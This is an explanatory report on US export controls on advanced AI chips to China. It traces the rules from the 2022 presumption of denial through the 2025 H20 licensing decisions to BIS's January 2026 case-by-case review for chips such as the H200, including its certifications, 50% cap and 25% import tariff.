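# US export controls on advanced AI chips to China: from presumed denial to case-by-case licensing

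## AI chips, export licenses and the controls of 2022 to 2024

Since October 2022, exporting the most capable American AI chips to China has required a license from the US government. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia sells most of them, and AMD is its main American rival. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses the licenses. It writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which directs it to control goods that could aid threatening military programs, help spread weapons of mass destruction or undermine US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights.

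For a little over three years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse license applications to export advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it moved a group of chips that includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The debate over loosening the controls began before that decision. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes one camp that wants controls lifted so that American firms stay competitive and Chinese firms stay reliant on them, and another that expects sales to fill gaps in China's own chip production. The earlier policy kept out only chips above certain performance levels, and Nvidia built products that stayed below them, though both camps often speak as if the policy had kept all AI chips out of China.

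### What the chips do

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying those numbers by others and adding up the results. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that does many thousands at once outperforms a general-purpose processor that does a few quickly. The chip's usefulness depends on its arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with its own memory) and how fast it exchanges data with neighboring chips.

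Training an AI model depends most on the speed of arithmetic and of the links between chips. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip when the controls began, does at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 would need about 77 years of nonstop computing at that speed. Developers therefore spread the job over thousands of chips, which must repeatedly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave the processors idle.

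Running the finished model makes different demands on the chip. The model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads the parameters from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 40-billion-parameter model takes up 80 gigabytes. An H200 reads about 4.8 terabytes a second, so it needs 17 milliseconds to read them all, while the arithmetic for that token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. For a single user, memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and most of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

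The division between training and running a model is only a tendency. Operators process many users' requests together, so one pass through the parameters covers all of them, and arithmetic speed matters again. Some recent training methods have the model write out many attempts at a problem and learn from the good ones, which makes part of training similar to running the model. Still, a rule based only on arithmetic speed mainly measures a chip's usefulness for training.

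The EAR measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A multiplication and the addition that goes with it count as two operations. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length stops a chipmaker from changing the result by picking another number format. On 8-bit numbers, the H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia's brochures often lead with speeds twice as high, which are possible only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. TPP excludes that speedup. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is the same.

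| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H800 | 990 | 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

The figures are rounded. Figures for the H200, MI325X and B200 come from the makers' published specifications. Figures for the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China, come from listings by the trade press and resellers. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the H200, H800 and H20 belong to the previous generation, Hopper.

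The H20 is unusual among the chips in the table because it has about a seventh of the H200's arithmetic speed but five sixths of its bandwidth. On the 40-billion-parameter model, it would take 20 milliseconds per token, compared with 17 for the H200, but the training job would take more than 500 chip-years on H20s, compared with 77 on H200s.

### Needing a license and getting one

The first question in export law is whether an item is subject to a license requirement, meaning that it may not go to a given destination without permission. The answer depends on how the regulations classify the item. AI chips above the thresholds fall under classification number 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

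An applicant's chances of getting a license depend on the license review policy, the standard by which the government judges the application. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show good reason for an exception. Case-by-case review starts without a presumption either way. BIS applies a third standard, a presumption of approval, to many friendlier destinations. The 2022 rule put the license requirement and the review policy in separate paragraphs of the EAR, and the January 2026 change altered only the review policy, so an H200 bound for China still needs a license. As Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains, the change covers only exports from the United States, and the presumption of denial still applies to the same chips when they are shipped from a third country or transferred within China.

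Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any license application submitted to BIS, and they have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides. An agency that objects can appeal to more senior panels and finally to the president.

The EAR also contains license exceptions, which let exporters who meet certain conditions ship goods without applying for the license they would otherwise need. One of these exceptions is important for the weaker AI chips.

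### October 2022: speed and interconnect

Before 2022, the United States controlled technology exports to China mostly by restricting named companies. BIS's Entity List names organizations that may not receive specified US items without a license, and the first Trump administration added Huawei and others to it. Restricting companies by name can leave gaps. In November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

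The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) controlled a class of chips for the whole country, whoever the buyer. According to the rule, China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare and signals intelligence, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. The specific cases in the rule's background section concern supercomputing and military supply. Of 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, four had ties to supercomputers that the US government believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. BIS also asserted uses of AI in that section but gave no comparable cases. It argued that the final use of a product is hard to establish because China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian industry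 and the armed forces. BIS used this argument to justify its controls on chipmaking, but it also applies to finished chips, because a rule that depends on knowing the user fails when outsiders can't tell who the user is.

The new classification covered chips that met two thresholds. A chip had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of speed that BIS later refined and renamed TPP, and be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, a figure that Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) quotes from the text. Nvidia's A100, the generation before Hopper, scores about 5,000 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second, so BIS seems to have set the thresholds just low enough to include it.

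License applications for chips above the threshold faced a presumption of denial. The same rule tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. Its only exception to the presumption was for equipment for plants in China under American or allied ownership, which was reviewed case by case. Chinese companies that wanted to buy H100s had no such exception.

The 2022 rule came with two new foreign direct product rules, which extend the EAR to foreign-made goods when their makers rely on specified US technology, software or tools. Controls limited to goods shipped from the United States would have had little force, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made in Taiwan. The new rules also closed off foreign foundries to Chinese designers of competing chips, since chips of this class were hard to make without American tools.

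The double threshold had an obvious weakness, because a chip that fell below either limit could still be exported. Within weeks, Nvidia had a version of the A100 for China, the A800, with chip-to-chip speed reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It later reduced the H100's chip-to-chip speed too and sold the result as the H800. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, and a developer with enough engineering skill can arrange a training run so that the chips exchange less data. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

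### October 2023: performance density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the thresholds because, it said, it had learned that chips outside the 2022 definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It also shifted its stated rationale from the 2022 focus on supercomputers and AI in general to frontier AI models, the largest and most capable of their time. It warned that these models could help their users design weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks.

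The new rule dropped the interconnect test and put any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the top tier. That included the A800, with a TPP of about 5,000, and the H800, with 15,800.

With the interconnect test gone, a designer might have tried selling the customer more, smaller chips. To address this, BIS introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimeters. Suppose a company splits a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 600 square millimeters into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of only 2,000, far below the 4,800 threshold, but its density is still 10. The rule puts a data-center chip in the top tier if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92, so all three chips need a license.

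The rule also created a middle tier below the top one. It covers data-center chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS thought a buyer with enough money could still train large systems on these chips.

The treatment of exports to China then depended on the tier:

- For top-tier data-center chips BIS required a license and presumed that it would refuse.
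- For middle-tier chips, and for chips above 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers (in practice, powerful gaming hardware), a license exception was available. The exporter had to notify BIS before the first shipment, and BIS and its partner agencies had 25 days to object. The exception did not extend to military users.
- Chips below both tiers needed no license under 3A090, though another classification or a listed buyer could still trigger one.

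A 2024 follow-up rule confirmed that computers containing a notifiable chip need the same notice, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*.

The 2023 rule also covered more countries. The presumption of denial applied to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. For a wider set of countries, BIS began to require licenses for top-tier chips but presumed approval unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS was concerned about diversion, the movement of chips to users or places that the rules did not allow. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. BIS only asked for public comments on renting chips over a network.

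Nvidia's next set of chips for China followed in November 2023. The H20 uses a Hopper processor with an area of about 814 square millimeters, much of it switched off, and its TPP of 2,370 gives a density of about 2.9. It falls about 30 TPP points short of the middle tier's first definition, and its density is below the 3.2 required by the second. Two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, also fell just outside the tier, according to figures circulating at the time. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,900 but a density of 3.1, just under the 3.2 threshold, while the L2 had a density above 5 but a TPP of about 1,540, just under the 1,600 threshold. These figures strongly suggest that the engineers worked from the regulation.

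### Why "blanket denial" is only roughly right

The policy of these years came close to a ban on exports to China of the H100, the H200 and everything faster, and people on both sides of the later debate describe it as a ban on AI chips. But even for these chips, the presumption of denial allowed BIS to consider and approve individual cases, which the Congressional Research Service says the 2023 rules clarified.

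The presumption of denial applied only to chips above the performance thresholds, which changed with each rule. Chinese buyers could lawfully get the A800 and H800 for about a year, and after that the H20. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so the H800, which was as fast as the H100 at arithmetic but had slower links, could be sold to China in 2023. From late 2023, fast arithmetic alone was enough for a chip to be restricted.

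Neither version counted memory bandwidth. The H20 reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100, which China could not buy, so the H20 was, if anything, better for serving a model to a small number of users. The 2023 rule could still serve BIS's stated aim of restricting chips for training frontier models, because a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100. But any comparison between a later policy of licensed sales and the policy before it should take into account that China had H20s under the earlier policy.

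The cycle of new rules and redesigned chips also gave buyers time to stockpile. When commenters asked for longer notice of new rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese firms stock up on chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers. Buyers could likewise stock up during the year the A800 and H800 were on sale, since they could infer from each new threshold which products might be restricted next. China's antitrust authority had already made stockpiling easier in 2020, when it required Nvidia, as a condition of approving an acquisition, to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

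### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, foundries and third countries

The Biden administration's last rules dealt less with Nvidia's sales to China than with other ways Chinese developers could get computing capacity, such as making chips domestically. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit in the same package as the processor, and Chinese firms depended on foreign suppliers for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) imposed controls on HBM destined for China, on the ground that advanced AI models and supercomputers need its capacity and bandwidth. The rule also covered foreign-made HBM, so it applied to the South Korean companies that dominate the market.

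The control applied to HBM as a component. Memory already packaged with a processor was subject to the rules for the processor. A Chinese chip designer could no longer buy HBM for its own accelerator, but Nvidia could still sell H20s containing the same kind of memory.

Another way was to have a foreign foundry make the chip under a false description. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei used design firms as intermediaries to get its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that also makes Nvidia's chips. According to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a foundry may not notice because its contract can forbid it to study the customer's design, and a design file does not readily reveal how fast the finished chip will be. A customer can also order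 silicon below the threshold from the foundry and have a separate packaging company build it into a chip above the threshold. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies now had to presume that chips from advanced production lines were top-tier products, which needed a license for every destination. A designer that BIS had approved or that met its criteria could overcome this presumption by vouching for the chips. Otherwise the foundry itself, or a packaging company on an approved list, could confirm that the finished product had few enough transistors. A foundry can check the production process and the transistor count, but not a customer's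 promise about performance. In the same document, BIS called its controls effective but conceded that they had "not entirely prevented the diversion" of chips to China. It did not estimate how many chips had been diverted.

Days earlier, BIS had issued its most ambitious rule yet, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing for top-tier chips to the whole world. Eighteen close US partners were exempt. Most other countries could buy chips within a cap on total computing power, or through data centers that BIS had approved in advance. China, Russia and North Korea stayed under the presumption of denial. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have changed little for direct sales of top-tier chips to China, which BIS already presumed it would deny. Its target was chips in third countries,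 including those that Chinese companies could rent there.

The AI diffusion rule never took effect in practice. Most of its requirements were due on May 15, 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it. The foundry rule, the HBM controls and the October 2023 thresholds remained in place. Nvidia's H20 was just below those thresholds, but in April 2025 the government told the company that this chip also needed a license.

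## The decisions of 2025 and the licensing rule of January 2026

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration required licenses to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, began to grant them, and then made it possible to export the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. The public learned of the H20 decisions mainly through company filings and officials' remarks, and only the H200 decision led to a published rule.

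### The H20 requirement and the 15% arrangement

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20. Nvidia (2025) disclosed to investors that the requirement covered exports to China and the other countries in Country Group D:5, and to companies headquartered there. It also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The published thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth. Instead of amending them, the government restricted chips by memory bandwidth through its notice to Nvidia.

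The official reason, as Nvidia relayed it, was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025). Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report, quotes a group that believed the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility where it trained a large model, "very likely in breach" of existing limits on chips for supercomputers. The group suspected DeepSeek of a similar breach.

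The decision was something of a reversal, since NPR had reported a pause in the planned restrictions earlier the same month (Feng, 2025, *Nvidia discloses that U.S. will limit sales of advanced chips to China*). Nvidia at first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, but in May it reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and supplies it had committed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect.

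The government started granting licenses in the summer, in July according to Fortune (2025) and in August according to Nvidia's filings. In August, the administration also announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers and that the government would take 15% of the proceeds. Fortune reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies wanting to sell sensitive technology to China.

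The reason for this change is harder to establish than the reason for the April requirement. The government published no regulation that might have explained it, and the H20 still had the same memory bandwidth that had worried officials four months earlier.

It was also unclear how the 15% would work. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in late August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% of H20 revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia therefore had no official text stating when to pay or how to calculate the share. In a filing that Capital Brief quotes, the company listed any request for such a share among its legal risks.

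Little money turned out to be at stake. By February 2026, Nvidia had earned about $60 million from H20s under the August licenses, so a 15% share would have been about $9 million. The same share of the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in early 2025 would have been $690 million.

### December 8, 2025: the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump (2025) announced on Truth Social that the United States would let Nvidia ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries. He said he had informed China's president, Xi Jinping, and that Xi had responded positively. The United States would receive 25%. The offer excluded Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin, and Trump said the Commerce Department was working out details for AMD and Intel, according to Fortune.

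Trump gave mostly economic reasons for the policy. He said it would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. He also complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that "nobody wanted". He seems to have meant chips like the H20, but Chinese buyers had paid $4.6 billion for H20s in part of a single quarter.

According to an unnamed source in ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China the Blackwell chips and selling it no American chips, which they thought would help Huawei sell its own. This more strategic argument depends on what Chinese buyers would do without the H200, not on the chip being harmless.

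The December decision is hard to reconcile with the reason given in April. If the H20's bandwidth made it a risk in a supercomputer, the H200 is a greater risk, because it has more bandwidth and does arithmetic much faster. Officials may have become more confident that they could control who received the chips, and Trump did promise conditions that would protect national security. BIS had to write those conditions.

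### BIS's reasons and procedure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new policy on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

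The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), contains little more argument. BIS called the change necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but it did not explain how sales to China would produce those benefits or return to the supercomputer risk raised in April. It described in more detail the conditions, which were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect the foundry capacity on which American buyers depend.

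BIS issued the change as a final rule without asking for public comment, which ECRA allows. Exporters and critics therefore had no formal chance to point out the several ambiguities in its conditions before the rule took effect.

### Which chips qualify

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is at about three quarters of each ceiling. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP within about 1% of the ceiling. The B200 exceeds both limits. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) calls the rule "relatively narrowly tailored" to the H200 and the MI325X, and these figures support that description.

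Unlike the earlier thresholds, the rule sets a limit on memory bandwidth. It sets none on chip-to-chip speed, which applicants only have to report.

According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Both Willkie Farr & Gallagher and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) treat this as a condition. This condition would prevent another round of Nvidia chips designed to fit the limits. For example, the B200 consists of two processors in one package, and half of one would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000, both under the ceilings. But a half-size B200 made for China would not have been on the American market in January 2026.

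The amended regulation, however, does not repeat the date in the summary. It requires applicants to report how many units they have shipped to American customers, and it caps exports at half that number, so a chip made only for China would have a cap of zero. But if a chipmaker launched a new model in the United States in mid-2026 and sold many there, the model could meet every requirement in the regulation despite missing the summary's date. How BIS would treat that model is unclear.

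The H20 is well under both ceilings, but Nvidia built it for China, so it would have few American sales to count. Its licenses came from the separate decisions of 2025.

### Supply for American customers

An applicant must certify, with supporting data, that filling a Chinese order will not delay an existing or new order from a customer in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This covers American orders for any of the applicant's advanced chips, so a late delivery of Blackwell chips to an American data center could count against a shipment of H200s to China.

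The applicant must also certify that the Chinese order will not divert global foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users. This is hard to promise if read literally, because TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on closely related production lines. When American buyers want more Blackwell chips than Nvidia can deliver, any production slot used for China's H200s might otherwise have made Blackwell chips for those buyers. An applicant could answer that something else, such as packaging or memory, limits Blackwell supply, or that the H200s have already been made.

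The assessment then depends on what the foundry would otherwise have made, and the applicant knows far more about that than BIS does. Morgan Lewis expected BIS to scrutinize applicants' claims about this, so it advised exporters to keep production forecasts and reports on capacity use.

### Who may use the chips

The applicant certifies that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, nor for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The EAR's definition of a military end user includes both the armed forces and organizations whose work is intended to support military uses. No company on BIS's Entity List may take part in the transaction. The certification does not mention the Pentagon's list of Chinese Military Companies.

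The same exclusions apply to remote access, the use of chips over a network. The buyer must have procedures for checking who its customers are, and the applicant must describe those procedures to BIS. Morgan Lewis considered this a significant departure because BIS had long held that providing remote access to a computer is not by itself an export. The January rule makes a buyer's rental business part of the license application, even though the rental itself may not need a license.

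The applicant must also list the intended remote users who rent the chips as infrastructure and are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. A Chinese cloud company must therefore list nearly all its intended customers for those chips before it has the chips to rent out, whereas a data center in a friendly country would list only a few.

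If the buyer or end user rents out computing capacity, the applicant must also verify that this provider will not transfer the weights (parameters) of models trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorizes the transfer. The provider also may not give a barred military or listed party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

This condition could apply broadly because the rule does not define "end user" for this purpose. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. If the term includes a person who downloads a model, a cloud company breaks the condition as soon as it publishes weights trained on licensed H200s. If the term means only someone who uses the chips, publication may be fine. The condition, as written, does not apply to a company that trains models for itself and rents out nothing.

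### Physical security and laboratory tests

The applicant only has to describe the physical security at the buyer's site. The rule sets no minimum for locks, guards or inventories.

The rule is much more specific about testing. Before export, a laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity match the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there and have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, apart from its fee. No company from China or another D:5 country may control it.

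The laboratory must review every shipment, but it may test a representative sample from each batch rather than every chip. Sampling makes sense if the worry is that an exporter might ship a faster model than the one BIS approved, since the whole batch would then be wrong. But it could miss a few altered chips in a large batch.

BIS's press release said the tests verify "performance and security", but the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only the technical specifications. A chip could therefore pass without anyone checking it for hidden functions or a way to track its location. The tests also end when the chips leave the country and do not cover who uses them afterward.

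An applicant that does not yet have the certification ready can still get case-by-case review if it commits to submitting it before export. BIS plans to check relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, though it is unclear how much it can check inside China.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of work in total, or 17 minutes each. But ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) predicts licenses for exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply".

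### The 50% cap

The cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half the amount of that chip that American customers have received for use in the United States.

Suppose American customers have received 1,000,000 H200s since the chip went on sale. At a TPP of 15,800 each, that makes 15.8 billion TPP. Exports to China may then reach 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 H200s. If American customers receive another 200,000, the cap rises to 600,000. China would then have received at most a third of the two countries' combined total. Sales to other countries don't count toward either total.

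Each product has its own cap. If AMD has shipped 100,000 MI325Xs in the United States, up to 50,000 may go to China, however many H200s Nvidia has sold. Sales of Blackwell chips do not raise the H200's cap.

The count also runs from the first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application, so the cap does not limit China to half of each year's American purchases. This matters for older chips. Suppose American buyers have moned on to Blackwell and take only 20,000 H200s in some quarter. The cap would still let an exporter with 500,000 unused units ship them all to China that quarter, 25 times the number sold in the United States, though the foundry and supply certifications might prevent it.

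BIS counts shipments of the product in the rule's introductory explanation, but aggregate TPP in the regulation itself. Morgan Lewis thinks either measure may be used. The two give the same answer for a single chip with fixed specifications, as in the example above.

Counting units and counting TPP would give different limits if a manufacturer sold a slower version in China and BIS treated both versions as one product. If 1,000,000 full-speed chips were sold in the United States, the limit for half-speed chips would be 500,000 by units but 1,000,000 by TPP. However, the regulation identifies a product by its specifications, including TPP, so a slower version is probably a separate product whose limit would depend on its own US sales.

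A larger difficulty is deciding which exports count toward the cap. Covington reads the cap as covering only the chips that the applicant exports under the license in question. On that reading, an exporter could get a license for 500,000 H200s and later a second for another 500,000, each within the cap. BIS's introductory explanation refers to aggregate shipments of the product to China and Macau, which would include the first 500,000 and leave nothing for the second license. The aggregate reading fits the purpose of the cap much better.

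It is also unclear whether each applicant has its own cap. Morgan Lewis compares a company's exports with that company's own shipments to American customers. Suppose that 200,000 of the 1,000,000 H200s in the example reached those customers through a server maker, which bought them from Nvidia and built them into its machines. Under this reading, the server maker could export 100,000 to China, and Nvidia could export 500,000 because its total includes the same 200,000 chips. Together they could export 600,000, whereas a shared cap would limit them to 500,000.

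The regulation refers to chips "exported to China or Macau" without naming an exporter, which supports reading the cap as shared by all exporters. BIS's stated aim of limiting China's capabilities relative to those of the United States also supports this reading, since which company ships the chips doesn't affect that aim. But applicants don't know what their competitors have exported or applied for, so a shared cap works only if BIS keeps the running total. The rule contains no procedure for telling applicants how much of the cap is left.

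### How the government collects the 25%

Trump had promised that 25% would go to the United States, and Covington described the plan as revenue sharing. In January, the government instead introduced an import tariff, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff took effect on the same day as the licensing rule.

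An import tariff can apply to chips bound for China because they have to pass through the United States first. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the new review policy covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory tests have to take place there. So the chips enter the United States, the importer pays a duty of 25% of their value, the laboratory tests them, and they leave for China. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the inspection required by its first H200 license would make the chips subject to the tariff.

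Chips that stay in the United States are mostly exempt from the tariff. The exemptions cover large data centers, research and development, startups, repairs, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the tariff as falling on chips not intended for use in the United States, which is nearly right. However, the data center exemption requires more than 100 megawatts of new AI load, so an established company importing H200s for a smaller site might have to pay the tariff unless another exemption applied.

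The tariff is narrower than the licensing policy. It applies to chips in two bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200, which fits the MI325X

Servers that contain such chips pay as well. Other chips that are below the licensing ceilings pay nothing:

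| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both licensing ceilings | Subject to the 25% tariff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | yes | no |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | yes | no |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | yes | yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | yes | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no | no |

An exporter with a license for H100s could thus send them to China through an American laboratory without paying this duty, even though H100s do arithmetic as fast as H200s.

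A tariff can also yield less than the same percentage of revenue, because the duty depends on the chips' value at the US border, which may be lower than the price in China. If an importer declares a chip at $20,000 and later sells it for $30,000, a 25% duty is $5,000, or about 17% of the sale price. The importer also owes the duty on entry, before a Chinese customer has paid and possibly before anyone knows whether Beijing will let the chips in.

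Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, under a procedure called drawback. Trump's proclamation bars drawback for this tariff. Without that clause, the government would have had to refund most of what it collected on chips bound for China.

The duty could also have been avoided by testing the chips in a foreign trade zone, an area on American soil that customs law treats as outside the country for most duties. The licensing rule seems to prevent this, because it requires testing in the "customs territory of the United States", a term that normally excludes such zones.

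The tariff's legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department's finding concerned American dependence on foreign-made semiconductors, not China's access to chips. ArentFox Schiff suggested that the tariff may be a way to collect the 25% without violating ECRA, which forbids the government to charge fees for license applications. It is unclear whether the courts would accept this approach.

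### What BIS still presumes it will deny

B200s and all other chips at or above either ceiling remain under the presumption of denial for China. The presumption also applies to chips below both ceilings if the applicant does not provide the certifications or commit to providing them.

The licensing policy for an H200 depends on where the chip is shipped from and where it is going. Shipments to China from third countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial, which also applies if a Chinese company that lawfully bought H200s wants to resell them to another company in China. The presumption also remains in place for the other countries in Country Group D:5.

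Chinese companies abroad are also excluded from case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent company, whose application would still face denial. Somewhat oddly, a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, where American inspectors have little access, but not for the same chips at its subsidiary in Singapore. Morgan Lewis sees the restriction as a way to prevent companies from routing orders through third countries.

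In November 2026, BIS added controls on data centers abroad that serve Chinese customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a license if a data center provides Chinese and certain other companies with more than 12 million TPP of remote computing, roughly the capacity of 760 H200s. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will review these applications case by case. The January rule had covered remote access only as a condition for chips going to China.

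Holland & Knight's list of significant changes includes no revision of the January policy on direct exports to China. On November 18, the day before the new controls took effect, Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) still described the January conditions as the terms for H200 sales.

### What BIS decides for itself

An applicant that meets every condition gets a review but has no right to a license. BIS and the other agencies decide whether to approve the export, and the rule does not specify how to weigh the considerations. BIS could refuse every application, or approve almost every one within the cap, without changing the regulation.

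The conditions leave BIS much of this discretion. The rule does not specify how long a delay to an American order must be before it counts, how thorough a buyer's customer checks must be, or how much physical security is enough. It sets no limit on how many chips a single Chinese company may receive. BIS can also disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for the exporters who use it until they find another.

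The policy's strictness therefore depends heavily on the people who apply it. ArentFox Schiff expected BIS to grant licenses as long as trade relations with China stayed warm, although the rule does not include trade relations among its criteria. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

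## What was approved and what reached China in 2026

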